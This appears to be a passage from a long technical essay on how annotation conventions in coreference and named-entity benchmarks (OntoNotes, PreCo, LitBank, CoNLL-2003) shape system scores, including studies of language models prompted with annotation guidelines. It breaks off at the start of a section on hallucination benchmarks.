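*Can we Fix the Scope for Coreference?* (Zeldes, 2021) collects some odd results of the OntoNotes rules. One *Wall Street Journal* article in the corpus uses "program trading" twice for the same practice, but the annotators linked neither mention because the guidelines treat any noun phrase with no article, or with "a" or "an", as generic. If the second mention had been "it", the annotators would have linked it. A system trained on OntoNotes therefore has to learn that "it" can refer back to "program trading" but a second "program trading" can't.

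The OntoNotes rule is based on the form of a phrase, so it also applies to phrases that aren't generic. One text in Zeldes's GUM corpus mentions "a wax figure" of a social media star and later "a wax figure of herself". Both phrases refer to one particular object at Madame Tussauds, but the rule would prevent annotators from linking them.

When a date is written in full, only the whole date counts as a mention, so the "1999" in "December 19, 1999" can't corefer with a "1999" standing alone. Annotators sometimes ignored this rule when following it gave too strange a result, for example by linking the "2005" in "March 18, 2005" to "the same year".

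In GUM, indefinite phrases, noun modifiers and the Y in "X is Y" make up about 19% of the expressions that refer back to something. They occur about 25 times per 1,000 words, compared with 20 for repeated names.

### Reasons for leaving phrases out

The main documented reason is that the OntoNotes project aimed for annotator agreement scores in the 90s, so its guidelines concentrated on easier phenomena, such as what a pronoun refers to. Zeldes, citing Sameer Pradhan, who organised competitions on the data, reports that the harder cases were a lower priority, though nobody considered them uninteresting.

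Chen and colleagues report that two OntoNotes annotators agreed at only 83.0 on MUC, a measure based on coreference links, and that each scored 89.6 on average against the adjudicated version. The corresponding figures for PreCo are 77.5 and 85.3. Chen and colleagues argue that the true difference is smaller, because the OntoNotes annotators started from a shared grammatical analysis of each text, while PreCo's started from raw text. If so, including generics, modifiers and "X is Y" pairs in PreCo lowered agreement only a little. The comparison is loose, though, because the texts and annotators also differ.

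Most disagreements between PreCo's annotators came from oversight, not unclear rules. Measured against the final labels, a single annotator had a precision of 87.3 but a recall of only 71.7. Annotators can easily miss that two mentions far apart in a text refer to the same person.

Marking more phrases also takes more time. A pass through a PreCo document took about 10 minutes, and each training document needed three passes (two annotators and a third person to merge their work). For 36,600 documents, that comes to roughly 18,000 hours. Chen and colleagues tried having a program suggest the links, but this saved little time and biased the labels. Two models did equally well on a test set labelled by hand, but when the labels were made with suggestions from one of the models, that model scored much higher than the other. About half of PreCo's mentions are singletons, so marking them adds a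 lot of work.

"X is Y" sentences also raise a problem of meaning. In an example linguists have long discussed, Henry Higgins, formerly sales director of Sudsy Soaps, became president of Dreamy Detergents. If annotators put all of these phrases in one group, the labels imply that the sales director is the president. Early datasets linked most such pairs, but the OntoNotes guidelines dropped them after this criticism.

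Zeldes thinks leaving out "X is Y" pairs was an overreaction. Many of them are harmless, as in "Elizabeth II is the Queen of England", and descriptions that change over time cause the same problem without them. A biography can call an officer named Gordon a Swedish major in one paragraph and a Russian general in another. A program also can't recover the missing links from grammar alone, because "this town is 35 minutes from the harbor" has the same form, but "this town" and "35 minutes" don't refer to the same thing.

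Zeldes would annotate the difficult types and give each its own label, as GUM's annotators do. This shouldn't lower agreement on the easy cases, and anyone who doesn't want the difficult ones could filter them out. Students annotating GUM reached an F1 of 0.861 against the adjudicated version, if two mentions count as the same when their core words match. I found no equally detailed figures for each type, which would show how much the difficult ones lower agreement.

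### How singletons move a score

The usual measures of coreference reward correct groups, and a singleton is a group that needs no linking. B-cubed shows the effect most clearly. For each gold mention *s*, let $G(s)$ be the gold group that contains it and $S(s)$ the system's group that contains it. With $M$ the set of gold mentions and $M'$ the set of mentions the system returned,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{s \in M} \frac{|G(s) \cap S(s)|}{|G(s)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|M'|} \sum_{s \in M'} \frac{|G(s) \cap S(s)|}{|S(s)|}.$$

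Recall is the share of a mention's true group that the system grouped with it, averaged over all gold mentions. Precision is the share of a mention's system group that is also in its true group, averaged over the system's mentions. F1 combines the two as before.

For example, a document might have ten mentions, six of them singletons and four in one group. System A finds all ten mentions but links none of them. Each singleton gets a recall of 1, and each of the other four gets 1/4, because the system's group for it contains only one of the four mentions. Recall is therefore (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7. Precision is 1, because no group contains a wrong mention, and F1 is 0.82. System B finds the group of four, links it correctly and returns nothing else. Its precision is also 1, but its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.57.

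| What the scorer counts | A: links nothing | B: finds only the group of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten mentions | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Only the four mentions in the group | 0.40 | 1 |
| Only groups of two or more, in the gold labels and in the output | 0 | 1 |

System A does no coreference resolution at all, and it wins by 25 points if the annotators marked singletons.

Published results usually give the CoNLL score, the average of the F1 scores from MUC, B-cubed and CEAF. MUC counts links, so singletons don't affect it. CEAF matches whole groups and gives a singleton as much weight as a group of four. In the example, the CoNLL score is 0.53 for system A and 0.61 for system B, so the average ranks them correctly, but by a small margin.

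The share of mentions that are singletons varies widely between datasets. *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution* (Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reports 0% in OntoNotes, 19.8% in LitBank (a corpus of English literature), 26.0% in a set of Quiz Bowl trivia questions and 52.0% in PreCo. *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (2022) reports 57,678 mentions in 350 Wikipedia articles from Phrase Detectives, of which 19,444 are not singletons, so about two thirds are singletons.

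Singletons make up a larger share of groups than of mentions, because each singleton is a whole group. In PreCo, they are 52% of mentions but about five in six groups. In the test data of *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026), 64.5% of the gold groups are singletons, yet two baselines and one entrant predicted no singletons.

### A ranking that depends on singletons

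Toshniwal and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different datasets and tested each version on the Quiz Bowl questions, which were not in any of the training data. They scored singletons and larger groups separately.

| Training data | Singletons only | Groups of two or more | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OntoNotes | 0.4 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| LitBank | 44.9 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| PreCo | 28.8 | 50.3 | 46.5 |

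(The overall figure isn't an average of the other two, which use different measures: plain F1 for singletons and the CoNLL score for larger groups.)

The model trained on LitBank comes first overall, 4 points ahead of the one trained on PreCo. On groups of two or more mentions, where the system has to link something, it comes last, 9 points behind. It was trained on only 80 documents, compared with 36,120 for PreCo.

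Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the LitBank-trained model's lead on Quiz Bowl to the marking rules. LitBank's annotators marked only certain kinds of things, such as people, places and organisations, and the Quiz Bowl annotators also marked only certain kinds, such as authors, characters and titles. A model that learned LitBank's restriction is therefore good at choosing what to mark in Quiz Bowl questions. This is useful if the user wants those mentions, but the overall score doesn't separate it from better coreference resolution.

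### What a model learns when singletons are missing

Singletons raise scores artificially, and Toshniwal and colleagues call their usefulness in applications arguable. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the score, but omitting them from the training data has a drawback.

OntoNotes can leave a phrase unmarked because it refers to nothing, like "the contrary" in "on the contrary", or because it refers to something the text never mentions again (a singleton). Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Singletons and Mention-based Features in Coreference Resolution via Multi-task Learning*, point out that a model trained on such data gets the same penalty for both and can't learn the difference. They trained a model on OntoGUM, a version of GUM converted to the OntoNotes rules, and recovered the singletons from the original corpus.

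Training the model to detect singletons as an extra task raised its score on the OntoGUM test set from 65.5 to 67.6, and adding the type of each entity raised it to 68.2. On two datasets from outside the training data, the model with both additions gained 2.3 points on average. These modest gains come from better linking, not from credit for singletons, because the scores count only groups of two or more mentions.

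OntoNotes doesn't mark singletons, so Toshniwal and colleagues trained a program to detect mentions, ran it on the corpus, and added as singletons the 60,000 unmarked phrases it rated most likely to be mentions. The coreference model's score on OntoNotes rose from 79.6 to 80.6. Its score on the Quiz Bowl questions rose from 36.4 to 40.1, almost entirely because it now found some singletons.

Leaving singletons unmarked does more harm when a system reads a text piece by piece, as in a live conversation. Grenander, Cohen and Steedman (2025), in *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations*, compared a model that sees the whole document with one that has to label each chunk before it sees the next. On OntoNotes, the chunk-by-chunk model scored 79.6 and the whole-document model 82.0. On LitBank, where annotators marked singletons, the chunk-by-chunk model scored 80.7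 and the whole-document model 78.2. Under the OntoNotes rules, a name in the first paragraph counts as a mention only if the text refers to the same entity again, so the chunk-by-chunk model has to predict whether it will. Grenander and colleagues suspect that this is a major cause of the drop on OntoNotes, though LitBank also differs from OntoNotes in genre and size.

Grenander and colleagues also tried to repair the output by adding every name that exactly matched another name in the document, but precision unexpectedly fell. In a check of 20 documents, about 40% of the resulting errors were places where the OntoNotes annotators had failed to link two identical names, often far apart. Another 20% were names in "X is Y" sentences, which the guidelines exclude. Grenander and colleagues infer that the best systems succeed partly by learning the quirks of OntoNotes annotation. That is plausible,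 since a system gets credit for reproducing an annotator's oversight.

### Failing to generalise, or following another definition

When a model trained on one dataset scores lower on others, researchers usually conclude that it generalises poorly. Porada and colleagues asked how much of the drop comes from differences in the datasets' annotation rules. They used seven English datasets: OntoNotes, PreCo, Phrase Detectives, OntoGUM, LitBank, the ARRAU corpus of news and conversation, and a set of television transcripts.

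Their method is disaggregated evaluation, which means scoring each type of mention separately. With $f_\theta$ the score of a model θ, $X$ the test data from the dataset it was trained on and $\hat{X}$ the test data from another dataset, they define the aggregate generalisation gap as

$$\text{AGG} = |f_\theta(X) - f_\theta(\hat{X})|$$

and the type generalisation gap, for mentions of type *t*, as

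$$\text{TGG} = |f_\theta(X_t) - f_\theta(\hat{X}_t)|.$$

If a model simply performs badly on new texts, the gap for each mention type should be similar to the gap for the whole dataset. If a type's gap is much larger, something about that type is different. The type scores use B-cubed, averaged only over mentions of that type and excluding singletons.

The formulas compare one model on two test sets. Porada and colleagues report gaps between two models on one test set, which is a better design because some test sets are harder than others. The models in the table below share the LingMess architecture, differ only in their training data, and are tested on PreCo's test set.

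| Mentions in PreCo's test set | Number | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 25,983 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 12.1 |
| Generic nouns | 3,520 | 12.0 | 70.5 | 58.5 |
| Noun modifiers | 2,163 | 5.0 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| Nested mentions | 1,760 | 11.6 | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| "X is Y" | 1,410 | 0.8 | 63.7 | 62.9 |

The four types add up to 34% of the mentions, or somewhat less if some mentions belong to two types. In the OntoNotes test set they add up to 9%.

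The four gaps, weighted by their shares, add up to about 20 points, more than the total gap of 12. This calculation is rough because F1 doesn't average as simply as recall, but it suggests that the model trained on OntoNotes does about as well as the other model on the mentions that both sets of rules cover.

In the reverse test, on the OntoNotes test set, the model trained on PreCo scored 14.0 on generic nouns and the one trained on OntoNotes scored 54.1. The PreCo model had higher recall (52.9 against 47.0) but much lower precision (8.1 against 63.8). It found more of the generic mentions that the OntoNotes annotators had marked, but scored poorly because it also marked many others that they had been instructed to leave out. The model also returned 1,158 mentions in "X is Y" sentences, where the gold labels have 12. One of these linked a guest in a television studio to the professor's name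 that followed "is", which most readers would call correct.

As with the two sets of labels for the Chicago sentence, no single output can be fully right on both datasets.

### What the correlation leaves open

Porada and colleagues say their study establishes only correlations. PreCo and OntoNotes differ in their rules, but also in genre, vocabulary, size and annotators. A model trained on news might do badly on generic nouns in exam passages partly because it has seen few such passages.

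OntoGUM provides a partial control because it applies the OntoNotes rules to different texts. The LingMess model trained on OntoNotes scored 79.5 on OntoNotes and 65.7 on OntoGUM. Since the score fell by about 14 points under nearly the same rules, different definitions can't fully explain why models do badly on new data. Some of this drop may come from how people applied the rules. Porada and colleagues found phrases such as "the bed itself" where models linked "itself" to the bed and the OntoGUM labels didn't. They also cite poor performance on nested mentions in OntoGUM, but the test set has only two, so that score means little.

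Phrase Detectives provides weaker evidence than the study's design suggests. A model trained on it scored 36.8 on the Phrase Detectives test set, while the model trained on OntoNotes scored 69.8. This may be partly because players supplied the training labels and experts supplied the test labels. But on the generic nouns in that test set, the Phrase Detectives model scored 44.4 and the OntoNotes model scored 8.3. That reversal is hard to explain unless the Phrase Detectives training labels taught the model to link generic nouns.

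The paper's discussion of these results also mistakenly counts "X is Y" pairs as coreference in both PreCo and Phrase Detectives. In the paper's own comparison of the rules, these pairs count as coreference only in PreCo. The scores fit the comparison, since the model trained on Phrase Detectives got zero on these pairs in both test sets.

A cleaner experiment would keep the texts the same and change only the rules. GUM and OntoGUM come close, because they contain the same documents annotated under two sets of guidelines. Porada and colleagues recommend looking for datasets with such minimal differences. They are less hopeful about scoring only the types that every dataset includes, because the boundaries of a type are often unclear and doing so wouldn't settle what coreference is supposed to mean.

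Porada's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes these findings using terms from the social sciences. Content validity is in doubt because researchers use competing definitions of coreference, so it isn't clear which one a score measures. Discriminant validity is in doubt because things other than the intended construct also affect scores. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same thing to agree, which they don't always do here. LinkAppend, a larger model trained on OntoNotes, beat LingMess on four of five other test sets but lost to it on LitBank, 64.3 to 65.5. LingMess tends to return fewer mentions, which could be an advantage on a dataset whose annotators marked only some kinds of things.

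### Large language models

Prompted language models have scored far below trained systems on OntoNotes. Grenander and colleagues list a score of 62.9 from Le and Ritter (2024), against 83.3 for LinkAppend. As with metaphor, some of that gap could come from conventions that a prompted model hasn't been trained on, such as leaving "program trading" unlinked.

Porada's thesis includes a test that avoids most of these conventions. The system gets a short passage, a pronoun and two candidate phrases, and only has to choose which phrase the pronoun refers to. It doesn't have to decide what to mark, so rules about singletons or generic nouns can't affect its score much. Five of the test's eleven datasets consist of puzzles in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", where replacing "yelled at" with "comforted" changes who was upset. The other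 six, including OntoNotes, use pronouns from ordinary texts.

Prompted Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters did better on the puzzles than Maverick, a system trained for coreference, but Maverick did better on some of the pronouns from ordinary texts. Marking rules therefore don't fully explain the language models' lower scores on ordinary text. The Llama models date from 2024 and are well behind the models of 2026, and Porada notes that other prompts might have produced better results.

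Language models can also learn a dataset's annotation conventions. In the test data of *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025), 67.4% of the gold groups are singletons, and in the output of two entrants built on language models, 70.6% and 71.1% are. A third produced far too few. The correct share varies across the competition's datasets because annotators marked singletons in some and not in others.

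## Names: where they begin, where they end and what type they get

Annotators disagree less about names than about coreference. Nearly everyone would mark "Chicago" in a news story, but they may differ on which type it gets and where the name starts and stops. Named entity recognition (NER), the task of finding and classifying names, is therefore a good task for separating errors in the gold labels from conventions that the system doesn't follow, both of which lower its score.

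### Errors and conventions in CoNLL-2003

In the Reuters stories of CoNLL-2003, each name is labelled as a person (PER), organisation (ORG), location (LOC) or miscellaneous (MISC). In *CLEANCONLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) checked the training, development and test data of the English corpus and published a corrected version. These are six of the cases they discuss.

| Text | Original label | CleanCoNLL label |
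| --- | --- | --- |
| "Green and black face paint" | Green: PER | none |
| "UK bookmakers William Hill" | William Hill: PER | ORG |
| "the cities of Manaus, Sao Paulo and Rio de Janeiro" | Manaus: none | LOC |
| "the man who kicked Australia to defeat" | Australia: LOC | ORG |
| "LA CLIPPERS AT NEW YORK" | NEW YORK: LOC | ORG |
| "U.S., French and British planes" | U.S.: LOC; French, British: MISC | the same |

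The original labels in the first three rows are factually wrong, because Green is a colour here, William Hill is a betting company and Manaus is a city. In the last three rows the annotators followed a rule, and their labels are not mistakes just because someone prefers another rule.

The rule behind the last row puts adjectives formed from names into MISC. It has odd results. The three air forces patrol the same area, but only the American one is tagged LOC. Rücker and Akbik doubt that a grammatical test belongs in a task that is otherwise about meaning. But the rule spares annotators some hard decisions. In "the Chinese keeper", the adjective might refer to the goalkeeper's nationality or to the national team, so without the rule an annotator would have to choose between LOC and ORG.

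### Two corrected test sets that contradict each other

The rule for teams goes back to the Message Understanding Conferences. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) explains that annotators should label a place name ORG if it stands for a local team and LOC if it stands for a national one. "Chicago" is therefore an organisation in "Chicago won game 1", while "Japan" is a location even in a sentence about Japan beginning the defence of its Asian Cup title.

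In *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) corrected the test set and kept this rule. Five annotators studied the guidelines, two of them checked each sentence, and they changed the labels in 186 sentences, or 5.38% of the test set. One is a football headline about a lucky win for Japan and a surprise defeat for China. The original annotators had labelled Japan a location and China a person. The China label is plainly wrong, but the two corrected versions replace it with different labels. The table gives the gold labels and the F1 that two possible outputs would get on this headline.

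| Gold labels | JAPAN | CHINA | F1 of an output with LOC, LOC | F1 of an output with ORG, ORG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | LOC | PER | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | LOC | LOC | 1 | 0 |
| CleanCoNLL | ORG | ORG | 0 | 1 |

Both research teams interpret the original guidelines the same way but disagree about whether to follow them. Rücker and Akbik switched to ORG because they wanted one rule for all sports teams, and annotators already use ORG for clubs, as in "Milan's 2-1 defeat". Rueda and colleagues accept that this removes an arbitrary distinction, but they kept the old rule in their corrected test set. Most systems train on the original training data, so changing the rule only in the test data would penalize them for applying the rule they learned.

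In fixture lists, the original annotators labelled the visiting team ORG and the home team LOC, as in "ORLANDO AT LA LAKERS". Wang and colleagues found one exception in more than a hundred cases. To get full marks, a system has to label the same team differently depending on whether it is playing away or at home. Wang and colleagues kept these labels because they were consistent. They also left league names unchanged, although annotators had marked the whole of "CENTRAL DIVISION" as MISC and only the first word of "ENGLISH PREMIER LEAGUE".

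Rueda and colleagues counted the label differences between the original test set and two corrected versions. The version by Wang and colleagues differs from the original in 309 word labels. The one by Reiss and colleagues (2020) differs in 565, partly because that team also changed some of the rules. The two corrected versions differ from each other in 544 labels, nearly as many as between the Reiss version and the original. Rueda and colleagues conclude that "no single interpretation of schema for NER is infallible".

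### What the corrections do to the scores

Rücker and Akbik changed 7.0% of all labels in the corpus: they gave 5.2% of the names a new type, and another 1.8% are names that they added or whose boundaries they moved. At an earlier stage the figure was 14.9%. They had derived types from the Wikipedia page that each name refers to, so "Italian" became a location or a team, and then they restored the original rule for adjectives to keep the data comparable with earlier work. More than half of the changes disappeared at that step. The size of the "correction" therefore depended mostly on one convention, which makes 14.9% a poor estimate of how many mistakes the first annotators made. (Even 7.0% includes the new rule for national teams.)

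Such adjectives account for more than half of MISC, which makes up 15.4% of the names with the rule and 7.1% without it. A MISC score therefore mostly measures how well a system recognises words like "Italian", rather than events, products and works of art.

Rücker and Akbik published both versions and trained four systems on each. All four scored 0.2 to 0.9 F1 points higher with the MISC rule, which Rücker and Akbik see as a sign of more consistent labels. The task is probably also easier, because a system that can label "Chinese" as MISC doesn't have to distinguish between the country and the team.

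Rücker and Akbik sampled 100 errors that FLERT, a leading system of the time, made on each version of the corpus. Two experts judged whether the system or the gold label was wrong, or whether both were defensible. On the original corpus, 47% of the sampled errors were correct predictions that the gold labels contradicted. The share was 31% on the version by Reiss and colleagues and 6% on CleanCoNLL.

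With samples of 100, the first figure could be off by about ten points either way. The experts had also relabelled the corpus, which Rücker and Akbik admit isn't ideal. They may have been inclined to favour predictions that matched their own decisions, such as labelling Australia's rugby side an ORG. Still, the scores fit the estimate. FLERT's F1 was 93.94 on the original corpus, about six points short of perfect. Removing 47% of that shortfall would raise F1 to about 96.8, and on CleanCoNLL it was 96.98. This is only a rough check, because the training data had changed as well.

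Rueda and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they trained three systems on the original training data and changed only the test set. F1 rose by 2.3 to 2.7 points and the order of the systems stayed the same, so the bad labels had mainly made the systems' scores too low. Part of the gain came from correcting a processing bug. In 43 of the 59 test documents that consist of sports tables, the bug had cut the headline in two near its 18th character. One sentence ended with "National Basketball" and the next began with "Association", so no system could return the full name.

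Even after the labels are corrected, an overall score depends on the mix of documents in the test set. Rueda and colleagues sorted the 231 test articles by subject and found 101 on sport, 67 on the economy and 63 on world events. After the corrections, LUKE, the best of their three systems, scored 98.3 on sport and 92.7 on the economy. It scored only 76.7 on economic articles that consist of data tables, which are full of obscure companies, ships' names and acronyms such as NYMEX. A bank would learn little from the overall score of 97.1 about how well LUKE handles economic documents.

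### Boundaries in OntoNotes

OntoNotes has name labels as well as coreference labels, with 18 types in about two million words and punctuation marks. Annotators marked the names in a single pass. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, compared the result with the project's own guidelines and sorted the problems into four groups:

- Some labels break the guidelines. Annotators should leave out "the" and mark only "White House", but in many places they marked "the White House".
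- Where the guidelines are unclear, annotators did different things. They included the possessive ending in the name before "successor" in one sentence about Boris Yeltsin, and left it out in "Yasser Arafat's proposal".
- Some labels are plainly wrong. In one sentence the word "interesting" has the label for countries and cities. In a few stretches of the telephone transcripts, one of them more than 5,000 lines long, the labels have slipped out of line with the words altogether.
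- A few cases are open to argument. In "Iran-Contra, Watergate, Monica", annotators labelled the first two as events and the third as a person, though it stands for a scandal too.

Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected the first three groups and did not change the fourth. They changed the span or type of about 8% of the names, and more than 90% of these changes only moved a boundary, mostly to remove an article, a possessive ending or a punctuation mark. Much of the work was semi-automatic. A script showed a person every name that began with "the" or "a", and the person decided whether to drop that word. Checking several thousand names this way took about an hour.

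They then trained and tested three NER programs on the old labels and on the new ones. Overall F1 improved by 1.23% on average, though some types gained more than 10%. The average gain is small for changes to 8% of the names, given that exact match counts a stray "the" as two errors. This is probably because the programs trained on the old labels had learned many of the bad boundaries. For example, "the White House" occurs often in both the training and the test data, so a program can learn its usual label and be marked correct.

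Whether "the" belongs to a name in CoNLL-2003 is purely a matter of convention, but once the guidelines exclude it, a label that includes it is wrong by the project's own standard. Outsiders can only recognize such errors if the project publishes its guidelines.

### What counts as a name at all

Two teams can annotate the same articles and still mark different things as names. CoNLL-2003 shares its text with AIDA, a benchmark for entity linking, the task of finding names and matching each one to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. Rücker and Akbik merged the two and found that 21.1% of the names in CoNLL-2003 have no link in AIDA. Some belong to people or companies that had no Wikipedia page when the annotators worked. Others have no link because the two teams marked names differently. For example, CoNLL-2003 has "Boeing 707" as a name, while AIDA has only "Boeing". The AIDA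 annotators also left out a few common names such as "EU" every time, for no clear reason, so a system that links "EU" to the European Union is always marked wrong.

Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, ran two systems on eight entity-linking datasets, including AIDA. Crowd workers then reviewed both the systems' links and the gold links, and could accept, change or remove each one. Between 10% and 70% of the accepted entities, depending on the dataset, were missing from the gold labels. Workers also often accepted a higher share of the systems' links than of the gold links.

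On ClueWeb, a collection of web pages, the gold labels contain 11,154 links, and one of the systems returned 23,114. Even if it had reproduced every gold link, its precision would have been about 48%.

Workers may have let some bad links through, because only one worker judged the links for each document and system, and accepting a plausible link takes less effort than finding a reason to reject it. But workers couldn't add links, so the count leaves out names that the gold labels and both systems missed. The study also can't show that the gold labels broke their own rules, since a worker would presumably accept both "Boeing" and "Boeing 707", and a link can be missing because the guidelines excluded it. Either way, the gold labels leave out a lot for a user who wants all the links in a document.

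### Language models that haven't learned the house rules

Most of the people, places and companies in these benchmarks appear in a large language model's training data, but the model is much less likely to have learned which type a particular annotation project assigns to each.

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, compared the errors of two systems on CoNLL-2003. LLaMA3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned on the corpus, had an F1 score of 93.85. BERT-MRC, an older system built on a much smaller model, scored 93.04. Despite the close scores, their errors differed. BERT-MRC's errors were mostly missed names. LLaMA missed fewer names, and its most common error, at 38.2% of its total, was giving the wrong type to a name it had found.

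Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the model's knowledge and the annotation guidelines. In "Permian cash prices", from a report on energy markets, LLaMA labelled "Permian" LOC, but the gold label is MISC because the annotators treated the word as an adjective. The Permian is a region, so LLaMA's answer is at least defensible. The explanation is plausible but based on reading examples. Wrong types made up 29.0% of BERT-MRC's errors, but BERT-MRC made more errors in total, so the difference to be explained is smaller than the percentages suggest.

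In another of Zhan and colleagues' examples, LLaMA's output seems to fit the CoNLL-2003 guidelines better than the gold labels do. A player says he has a contract to play in "the Super 12 next year". The Super 12 was a rugby competition, and the guidelines put events in MISC. LLaMA labelled it MISC, but the gold labels leave it unmarked, and Zhan and colleagues count LLaMA's label as over-extraction.

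Zhan and colleagues also replaced the labels PER, ORG, LOC and MISC with the letters A to D and trained eight language models on the result. F1 barely changed. It moved by 0.01 points on average when the letters were not explained and fell by 0.17 when they were. They take this as evidence that the models learn to recognise names and don't just recall stored pairs of names and labels. It also means that the words "person" and "organisation" add almost nothing once a model has some 14,000 labelled sentences to learn from, because those examples contain everything it needs to know about the categories, including the conventions.

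Without training, a model has only the prompt to go on. In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) tested models on 13 German datasets, from parliamentary debates to archaeology reports, using prompts that briefly described each type. They scored the answers by exact match and by a lenient rule that accepts small differences in wording, then repeated the test with five worked examples in the prompt. These are the averages over the twelve datasets used in both tests.

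| Model | Exact F1, no examples | Exact F1, five examples | Lenient F1, no examples | Lenient F1, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 8B | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.481 | 0.542 | 0.624 | 0.663 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.507 | 0.560 | 0.663 | 0.688 |

Without examples, the models lose 14 to 18 points to small differences in wording. Brinner and colleagues explain that their prompts don't specify whether to return "the European Court" or "European Court", or "Mr. Smith" or "Smith", so a model has to guess. They conclude that the examples mainly teach such conventions, since exact scores rise more than lenient ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Lenient scores rise about half as much as exact ones, so roughly half of the benefit doesn't come from fixing small differences in the span. Some of that half may still come from learning conventions,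 because the lenient rule requires the right type, which also depends on each dataset's conventions.

### Giving the model the rules

If the problem is that models haven't seen the guidelines, one fix could be to put them in the prompt. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*. They used the NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of medical abstracts in which annotators marked diseases. The corpus has unusual rules. It splits diseases into four categories, one of them for disease names that modify another noun. It counts "tumor" as a disease because the medical vocabulary the project followed lists it as one, and it labels "APC" as a disease even where the term refers to a gene. GPT-4o tended to skip both terms.

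| Prompt | Exact match | Exact span, any category | Overlapping span, any category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short instruction | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| With the guidelines | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Guidelines revised by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guidelines revised by a person | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The figures are F1 scores. In the first row, GPT-4o looks poor by exact match and quite good by the loosest measure, so about half of its apparent failure comes from the corpus's categories and boundaries. The guidelines add ten points to the strict score and four to the loosest. (The paper's text describes a rise from 0.36 to 0.58 as the effect of incorporating guidelines, but the last eight of those points needed an expert to rewrite them after looking at the model's mistakes.)

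A year later, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, repeated the experiment with newer models and three corpora. On the NCBI corpus, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short instruction and 0.73 with the original human guidelines. On BC5CDR, where annotators only had to distinguish chemicals from diseases, its score rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The guidelines helped most where the categories were least obvious, as one would expect if the model lacked knowledge of the annotation conventions and not medical knowledge. Letting the model revise the guidelines after seeing its errors on ten documents added only one to three points.

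Written rules don't always convey the whole convention. Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) built the *IntLawNER* benchmark from the texts of international courts and the UN Security Council. It has seven types of legal reference and its own rules for assigning them. For example, EU regulations and directives count as domestic law, and a document called a "declaration" is a treaty only if it binds states. All nine language models had the full glossary of labels in their prompts, but adding five hand-picked examples of difficult distinctions still improved every one of them. The gains in F1 ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 72.3 to 87.1. Sonnet's F1 on domestic law alone rose from 54 to 84.

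Claude Opus 4.6, which had also drafted the labels, got the best score, 87.3. Human reviewers accepted 89.6% of the final spans exactly as Opus had marked them. In the coreference corpus PreCo, a model whose suggestions had helped the annotators got an inflated score. Opus's score may be similarly inflated, although Opus came only fourth before it saw the examples. The large gains from a handful of examples are harder to attribute to this bias, since models from other companies also gained, though most gained less.

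### Is following the rules a skill worth testing?

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the benchmarks, because organisations that pay for annotation have good reasons for their rules, and a system that can't follow them is of limited use. On this view, a model that labels "Permian" LOC after being told to put adjectives in MISC has made a mistake that matters.

The experiments with guidelines support this defence up to a point, because models differ in how well they use written rules. On the NCBI corpus, adding the guidelines raised GPT-4o's score by 10 points and GPT-5's by 27, though the two studies used different prompts and documents. Kim, Kim and Aizawa also found that models given the guidelines did better when they had more room to reason. With more room, GPT-5 gained 4 points on the same corpus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 15. A benchmark that gives models the rules can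 therefore measure how well they use them.

But the defence only covers models that have seen the rules, either in writing or through training examples. A prompt that asks for persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names doesn't specify that Japan's football team counts as a location. ORG is a reasonable answer to that prompt, and a model that answers LOC may have seen the benchmark before. Rueda and colleagues think their systems probably saw the CoNLL-2003 data in pretraining, since the corpus has circulated for two decades. Comparing a model prompted this way with one trained on the training set therefore confuses the ability to recognise names with access to the conventions.

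Scores also depend on whether the gold labels follow the guidelines. If a model gets the OntoNotes guidelines in its prompt and leaves "the" out of "the White House", as they require, its answer is marked wrong wherever the annotators forgot the rule. A system that has learned the annotators' habits from the training data is marked right in those places.

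## Errors in machine-written text: how much of a sentence is wrong

Names have fairly clear boundaries, so annotators mostly disagree over whether to include a "the" or a possessive ending, but it is often unclear where a mistake in machine-written text starts and ends. In an example from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a language model had to explain, from a few web passages, how to prepare for an ultrasound. The passages recommend weeks 20 to 32 for good 3D pictures and weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones. The model recommended going "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The gold span covers all eleven words, but an editor could fix the answer by changing the two numbers or by deleting "for the best pictures".

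Benchmarks of errors in machine-written text test programs that check the output of other programs. Some cover hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the model's sources don't support, and others cover translation errors.

### What to mark, and what to judge it against

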